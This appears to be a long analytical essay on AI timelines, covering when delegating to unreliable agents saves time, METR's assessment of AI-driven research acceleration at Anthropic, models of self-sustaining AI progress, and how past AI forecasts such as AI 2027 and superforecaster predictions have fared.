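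Someone who expects AGI by 2028 can reply that a laboratory doesn't need agents that work alone for a year, because people can divide the work into shorter tasks and check each result before starting the next. That may well be enough to speed up research, but a person would still be in charge of the project, and AGI by most definitions shouldn't need one.

### When an unreliable agent saves time

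An agent that fails at half its tasks can still be useful. Suppose a person would need time *t* to do a task alone, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and it takes the person time *c* to explain the task and check the result. If the person has to do the whole task after a failure, the average time is

*T* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*t*

Delegating a task to an agent saves time only if explaining the task and checking the result take less time than the agent's chance of success multiplied by the time a person would need to do the task. For a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success, the limit is about 83 minutes. At 25%, it is 45 minutes.

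The formula also shows how a capable model can slow people down. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. The tools slowed them down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, though the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them faster. If a model has a 40% chance of completing a one-hour task, and explaining the task and checking the result take 35 minutes, the average time is 71 minutes. That is about 18% longer than doing the task without AI, close to the slowdown METR found. Raising the chance of success to 80% cuts the average to 47 minutes.

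The developers in the trial knew their projects very well, so they could work quickly without AI and had high standards for the result. The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated how useful AI was to such developers in early 2025, but we can infer little from it about the agents of late 2026.

The range for the speed-up from AI in METR's follow-up reached only 1.2-fold, but the result was harder to interpret because of who agreed to take part. A randomised trial needs people who will work without AI, and the more useful the tools become, the less representative those people are. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes work on other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave. Analysing those records doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it can't show directly how long the same person would have taken without it.

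Infobae reports that in one OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The researchers build such models for a living, so their opinion may be generous, and their behaviour is more convincing evidence. According to OpenAI, several teams held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as the company knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people.

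Troubleshooting suits agents because a researcher often finds out quickly whether a suggestion has worked, so even advice that is often wrong can save time.

### Work that needs judgement

For work that depends heavily on judgement, *c* can be almost as large as *t*. Judging whether a research plan is good may require thinking about it nearly as hard as its author did, or carrying it out.

Models did this kind of work when they designed evaluations for METR's November update, and the staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another task from the update, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, told the magazine he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would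 take much more work.

The result on designing evaluations is striking, but it is weak evidence about the trend. "Useful" is a threshold, and METR's staff, who design evaluations professionally, probably set it high. Models could get much better at the task for a year while the number of useful designs stayed at zero, and then appear to improve suddenly. A graded score would be better for forecasting.

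Philosophy is also hard to test because no program can grade an argument, so people must set the standard for a good score. A model that disagreed with those people for good reasons would score lower than one that had learned to imitate them. This seems unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, but it will become a bigger problem if models approach expert level.

Ordinary programming also needs judgement. In SWE-bench, models try to fix real faults in open-source software, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, rejected half of the fixes that passed, mostly because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject plenty of human code, so some of those rejections reflect high standards rather than a weakness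 specific to AI.

Still, requiring a maintainer's approval on top of passing the tests most affects horizons measured at high success rates. If a maintainer accepts half of the fixes that pass, a model that passes every test gets only half its work accepted, so it would have no 80% horizon by the maintainer's standard, however long its horizon by the tests. In practice, maintainers probably reject small fixes less often than large ones, so the effect would be less extreme, but it may be one reason why the 80% horizons at OpenAI and Google are so short.

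TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents still have trouble with software quality and planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Better training could fix much of this, since developers can reward clean code as well as code that works. Software quality is probably easier to improve than experiment planning, because a reviewer can judge a piece of code in an afternoon, while an experiment may run for weeks before anyone knows whether it was worth doing.

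## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI agents keep improving at recent rates, OpenAI's figures suggest they won't be able to do a year of research on their own until 2029 or later. People who still expect AGI by 2028 mostly expect AI to speed up progress by accelerating the research that improves it. Something like this seems to have begun at Anthropic, where progress is about twice as fast as it was a year ago. But a company can double its pace with AI's help and still be far from research progress that keeps accelerating by itself.

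### How strong the feedback has to be

People usually call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but they use the term inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that helps improve itself, while others mean AI that builds its successor with no human help. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether AI progress would keep accelerating if nobody added more researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

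In the simplest case, the answer depends on *r*, the number of doublings of software ability that a company gains from each doubling of research effort. If AI does all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips, halving the computing power each AI researcher needs lets the company run twice as many. That doubling of effort produces *r* further doublings of software ability, which produce *r*² more, and so on.

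| Round | Doublings gained if *r* = 0.5 | Doublings gained if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 2.07 |
| Total, however many rounds follow | 2 | No limit |

With *r* = 0.5, the gains die out after a fourfold improvement. With *r* = 1.2, software is more than 170 times better after five rounds, and each round adds more than the last. Full automation of AI research therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

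Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. According to the studies they cite, staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The next table uses several published estimates of how fast software improves and assumes that effort triples every year.

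| Yearly growth in software efficiency | *r* |
|---|---|
| 2.55-fold (computing power needed to match GPT-2, 2019–2026) | 0.85 |
| 3-fold (pretraining only) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages, a newer estimate) | 2.1 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1, so the published data can't settle the matter. *r* also isn't the whole story while people still do much of the research. It has to be multiplied by two other quantities: how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and how much more capable models become when software improves. If the product, *L*, stays below 1 and outside inputs keep growing steadily, their model implies that AI's help eventually makes progress faster by a factor of

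1 / (1 − *L*)

At *L* = 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but it slows down if the company stops adding people and chips. Progress can accelerate without adding more of them only if *L* exceeds 1.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is the report behind the November forecasts, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR received no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team received a job offer from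 Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. Other reasonable choices of data and method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

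When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Under either explanation, 1.9 is a poor estimate of the speed-up across the whole industry.

The result depends heavily on the newest models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR had scores for three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. According to Infobae, Anthropic's own estimate was 1.7 before METR added the latest data. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a different explanation, in which Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old rate.

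Unlike a faster rate, a one-time jump brings every later model forward by the same amount. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. On that reading, part of the 1.9 came from a single event that Anthropic may not be able to repeat.

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster. It guesses that AI caused 80% of the current acceleration. That would be 0.72 of the extra 0.9, which gives the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project used. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described some early signs of such contributions.

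### What the staff's own estimates are worth

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

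Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a true fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It describes such a gain as very unlikely. Many respondents probably have something narrower in mind, such as how much longer a piece of code would have taken them to write without AI. In a survey of AI use that METR (2026) published in May, the median self-reported gain in speed was threefold, but the gain in the value of the work was only 1.4- to twofold.

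Code output is slightly better evidence of a speedup because it can be counted. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers got more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He notes that others at METR disagree, and AI-written code may well be less concise.

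Even if labour truly increased 12-fold, the pace of progress could only about double. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If progress depends on labour to the power of one-third, with chips and other inputs accounting for the rest, 12 times the labour would make progress only 2.3 times as fast.

### What Anthropic redacted

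Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, forecasts and several measures that linked the data to the conclusions. Outsiders would need much of this to estimate *L*. They can see that scores rose faster, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about the cause more than METR says is ideal. Even the full evidence might not have settled the question, since METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

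ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defending the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding methods but a weaker one for hiding totals, such as how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, because a rival would learn little from them about how to achieve the same gains.

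Anthropic also has conflicting incentives. Rapid progress appeals to investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares. But its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's (2026) summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

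In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the speedup might already have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. By November, Anthropic's share-offering document said that the company might "imminently" meet the threshold.

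McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against the policy. Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in a post on 4 December, but a loss curve can't show what made progress faster. The analysis would help outsiders most if it included the figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produced.

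### Other explanations for the speed-up

Anthropic's scores on Epoch's index may have started rising faster in late 2025 because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had a year earlier, rather than because coding agents sped up its research. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and each company's scores rose in a roughly straight line after its acceleration. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

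This would also help explain why the speed-up is only 1.4 when METR includes other developers. If OpenAI had already accelerated by October 2025, the industry's earlier rate would have been higher, so the later change would look smaller.

The reply to such explanations, as Rodriguez describes it, is that a research breakthrough, new data or a burst of hiring may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. On nostalgebraist's account, however, OpenAI's faster rate also lasted after a single change of method, so a year at the higher rate fits both explanations. A further rise would help distinguish them, because better models should keep increasing Anthropic's pace as they improve, while a late adoption of reinforcement learning would more likely leave it steady.

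Extra spending is another possible cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but money also buys staff, data, chips for experiments and agent time. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, so METR couldn't verify whether capability research had received a larger share.

AI's contribution to research depends partly on spending. If a company buys ten times as much agent time from the same model, AI does more of the research, but the model hasn't improved. The speed-up lasts only as long as the company can keep increasing its spending. But better models also earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues include this as a second, slower feedback loop.

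### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

In September, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the feedback is now. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That makes *L* about 0.6, which would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. They add that the gain per point has been rising, so the 15% threshold could be close. But if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, as people often do, the 9% estimate is too high.

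METR's figures lead to a similar result. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast and the pace has settled there, *L* is about 0.4.

Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak, which puts *L* between 0.1 and 0.2. AI would then speed up long-run progress by only 11–25%. His estimate is consistent with METR's if the current speed-up is temporary. When research effort suddenly rises, progress is faster at first, then slows again as the remaining improvements get harder to find.

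His evidence comes largely from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments measured research output, doubling output at that rate would take more than 1,000 times as many tokens. But chips limit the number of experiments, and an agent might use its tokens to design a better experiment or to show that a bad one isn't worth running. The ratio suggests that AI's contribution to research has grown less than its token use, but it doesn't measure how much better the experiments became.

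Running more agents in parallel may not overcome this. Models that predict an intelligence explosion often assume that extra AI researchers are very productive. In one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers they write. In another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. The experiments that Naam reviews suggest that gains on hard problems are closer to logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of agents adds at most a fixed amount.

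Suppose that one, two, four and eight agents produce 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of research a month, and that each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 1, 1.3, 2 and 3.2 months, so progress slows down, as Naam expects, even though every doubling lets the company run twice as many agents. But if each doubling takes only 20% more research than the last, the time per doubling falls at first, and none takes longer than the first until the 17th. By then software would be about 65,000 times as efficient, so AI could improve a great deal even if the loop can't sustain itself forever.

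OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows what large numbers of agents may be able to do. About 10,000 ran at once for 88 hours, for a total of about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years. Naam replies that this figure counts the agents OpenAI ran and doesn't measure how much each one added. A smaller team might have found the same proof or none, and we can't tell which from a single success. Naam's evidence also concerns more copies of the same model, whereas Dario Amodei imagines copies that are each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner. Naam acknowledges that there is little data on large groups of agents.

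A shortage of chips for experiments is harder to overcome with more agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. As with drug trials, the time experiments take limits how much faster the research can go. If an idea takes one week of human work and three weeks of experiments, doing the human work ten times as fast makes the whole process only about 1.3 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to avoid bad experiments or get the same information from smaller ones. That depends on research taste, which is one reason forecasters care so much about tests such as TasteVal.

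AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. If two parts each account for half the cost, making one free only halves the total. Some parts also have a natural limit. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this uneven improvement to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that improved less hold it back.

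METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence of any that would stop further progress within 12 months. Its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so critics can't check whether METR missed the bottleneck they have in mind.

### What a doubled pace does to 2028

How much a faster pace affects the date of AGI depends mostly on how long that pace lasts. The next table shows the distance left to AGI at the start of 2027, measured in years of progress at the old pace. In the last column, progress runs at twice the old pace in 2027, four times in 2028, eight times in 2029 and so on.

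| Distance to AGI at the old pace | Old pace returns at once | Doubled pace ends after 2027 | Doubled pace lasts | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | End of 2030 | End of 2029 | End of 2028 | Mid-2028 |
| 8 years | End of 2034 | End of 2033 | End of 2030 | Spring 2029 |
| 16 years | End of 2042 | End of 2041 | End of 2034 | Early 2030 |

If the doubled pace fades after a year, AGI arrives only one year sooner, no matter how far away it was. If the doubled pace lasts, AGI arrives by the end of 2028 only if it was within four years at the old pace. Someone who thought it was 16 years away at the old pace could expect it by 2030 only if the pace kept rising.

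Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's projection from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Both projections assume that *L* will reach or nearly reach 1 very soon.

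The doubled pace also can't be applied to every forecast. METR's latest estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months already includes recent models, so halving it to allow for AI's help would count part of the acceleration twice. For the industry, METR's figure of 1.4 is a better starting point than 1.9. At that pace, AGI that would otherwise be four years away would arrive in late 2029.

METR's figures also cover only well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities these tasks test, which may be enough to improve algorithms, from the broader ones that most jobs need. If AI gets better at optimising its own training but no better at learning a job over several months, the feedback could keep strengthening without bringing AGI much closer, unless automated researchers found a way to give it that ability.

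## How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AGI in 2028 can't be checked yet, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI can. Since 2022, survey panels have mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. Executives and others who make bold public predictions have mostly overestimated it. Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now have been right.

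### Scoring a 2.3% forecast

The best-known miss comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

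The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. For one question it is

*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible.

| Forecast of gold by July 2025 | Brier score, given that it happened | Brier score if it hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.0005 |
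| Experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| A coin toss, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 2.3% forecast could have been reasonable despite its terrible score. Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, and if one does, their average score will be an excellent 0.023. The bigger problem is that the superforecasters also underestimated progress in their other AI forecasts. On the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, they gave chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, respectively, to the results that AI achieved, while the experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

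Across the 38 questions with known answers, which covered energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons as well as AI, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters less so. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

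Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Benjamin Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel in August 2025. His forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. The table uses figures Todd published in October 2026, when he scored his own and others' forecasts.

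| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
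| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd blames part of his error on how he read benchmark scores. Early in a benchmark's life, scores tend to grow by a steady multiple, but it is natural to see a score double from 2% to 4% and expect another two points next year. Adding two points a year would take the score from 4% to 10% in three years, while doubling every year would take it to 32%.

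AI researchers' forecasts were even further off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Riemann proof came 28 years before that. Researchers with a median of 2054 would still have given some chance to an earlier date, so they were less wrong than the gap suggests. A strict judge might also say that a mathematician working with Claude solved the problem, rather than AI alone. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

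Some sceptics' forecasts were no more accurate. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely to emerge within a year. Todd reports that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she decided that her forecast was much too conservative. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon in September suggests that her first forecast was too low. But if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be nearer 80 hours than 100 at the end of December, so she may have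 overcorrected.

Cotra's earlier and better-known forecast shows how one wrong input can make a careful model inaccurate. Her 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated when developers could afford enough computing power for human-level AI. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective in which Scott Alexander found that she was close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, while the actual rate makes them about 243 times as efficient. She had based her rate mainly on research on an old image-recognition task where most of the easy improvements had already been made, and she had said she was least sure of this input.

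Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate or even too high. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's results for a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Their median forecasts for two of the five benchmarks were almost exactly right, including 40% for FrontierMath against an actual 40.7%. They were too low on computer use and cybersecurity, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where they expected 88% and the best model scored 80.9%. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, yet the group underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that they forecast combined revenue of $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that the companies reached $30.4 billion.

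### Forecasts that were too fast

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines couldn't do this by 1985 and still can't.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists and that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The advice was clearly wrong. Between 2014 and 2023 the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17%, to about 36,000, and there is still a shortage, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The forecast is harder to grade. The Ledger marks it as a miss because the profession kept growing, but a system could read scans better than a person without taking over the rest of the job, and Hinton may have partly misjudged what that job involves.

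Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor grades this as mostly false but cautions that AI is so uneven that such a claim is hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within a year. The first deadline passed in September 2025. Both Taylor and the Ledger count the claim as wrong, and for programmers as a whole it was. It looks more accurate for enthusiasts, since Andrej Karpathy was leaving about 80% of his code to agents by December. Taylor also objects to counting lines of code. Even if an agent writes 90% of the lines, a person still decides what to build and whether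 it works, so AI wouldn't necessarily be doing 90% of a programmer's job.

Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months. His rule of thumb is that what they expect in six months takes six to 18 months. That fits Amodei's claim fairly well if the claim is about programmers like Karpathy, but it doesn't fit Musk's forecast.

Taylor finds that the predictions about 2025 she collected mostly overestimated AI, while Todd finds that almost everyone underestimated it. Both can be right because they looked at different kinds of forecast. Todd relies mainly on surveys, where the organisers choose the questions and everybody has to answer. Taylor collects what people chose to say in public, and, as she points out, people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to think that AI is about to do something impressive. The Ledger has the same bias.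 Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, but it sets out to record "the loudest public predictions". (Its grades also rely on AI models to check the evidence, so they are better as a guide to sources than as verdicts.)

Cautious public predictions have sometimes been accurate. Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no AI system would solve more than four of the difficult tasks he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on, and Taylor grades the prediction as correct.

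Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They deserve some credit, because plenty of people predicted otherwise. Taylor's list includes a claim that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. But predicting no large effect was also easy, because large economies rarely change much in a year or two. Anyone who simply assumed that nothing would change would have made the same forecast.

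AGI forecasts have a poor record. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years away when the prediction was made. The experts disagreed widely with one another, and their predictions as a group were similar to those of non-experts and to those that had already proved wrong.

A forecaster who always says AGI is 20 years away will be wrong until the last 20 years before it arrives. It is therefore useful to check whether a forecaster's predicted date gets closer as time passes. Musk's predicted date stayed a year away. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecasts have remained between 2027 and about 2030 since the summer of 2024, although for slightly different milestones. A date that stays fixed does get closer, though it can still be wrong.

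### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario contains dozens of specific claims about 2025 and 2026, and its authors have graded them twice. For each measurable claim, they compared the actual pace of change with the predicted pace. For example, in the scenario, the leading company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI, worth $300 billion at publication, had reached $500 billion by October, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

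| Claim | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

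Overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Most of the scenario's descriptive claims held up, including its prediction that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

That 65% depends on several choices. It is an average by category, to keep the seven predictions about computing power from dominating the 15 measurable ones. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on their published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so grading the graph seems fairer.

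By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the second grading left out some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where SWE-bench scores had fallen well short of the forecast. The update lists public attention as the biggest error, since the survey used to track it showed no increase in concern about AI. It also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026.

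Naam grades the scenario much more harshly, calculating that it overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. He compares the forecast with the tasks that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete at an 80% success rate, while the authors' grade mixes revenue, chips and benchmarks. The 80% figures are uncertain, but that alone can't explain a 100-fold error. *AI 2027* predicted the growth of AI companies and their test scores well, but did poorly at predicting how much real research their agents could do alone.

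Lifland and colleagues, who wrote the scenario, have recently erred in the other direction. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave November's AI-driven speed-up less than a 4% chance. If METR's estimate of the speed-up is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad.

Kokotajlo also wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It predicted that models would reason in written steps, that developers would spend more computing power on running them, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that training runs would cost $100 million. Astral Codex Ten lists some of its errors. The chip restrictions came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. The scenario also predicted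 a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not appear. Even the sceptic Dan Williams thinks that it held up surprisingly well, and that forecasters like Kokotajlo have a better record on AI's abilities than many of their critics.

### How many separate tests there have been

This record is less conclusive than it looks, because many of the questions follow the same trend. If the four AI results from the 2022 tournament were unrelated, for example, the chance of all four happening would be the product of their separate chances. That would be about 3 in 100,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures, so the results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1.

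But suppose one underlying trend drives all four results, so that any AI good enough for Olympiad gold would also have done at least as well on the benchmarks. The chance of all four is then the chance of the gold medal, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. The same results now favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The right figure is probably somewhere in between.

The misses since 2024 overlap in the same way. Time horizons and scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro all rose faster than people expected after developers began training models to reason, and revenue rose partly because the models had become more useful. Anyone who failed to foresee that change was likely to be wrong about all of these measures. Forecasters missed one large acceleration, perhaps two, rather than a dozen separate events. One large slowdown would be enough to make those who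 expect fast progress wrong about a similar list of measures.

People who forecast benchmarks well also may not forecast AGI well. Epoch AI points out that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil could expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because Erdil thought the scores were weaker evidence of how close it is. Even if every FrontierMath result matched what both men expected, it wouldn't show which of them was right about AGI.

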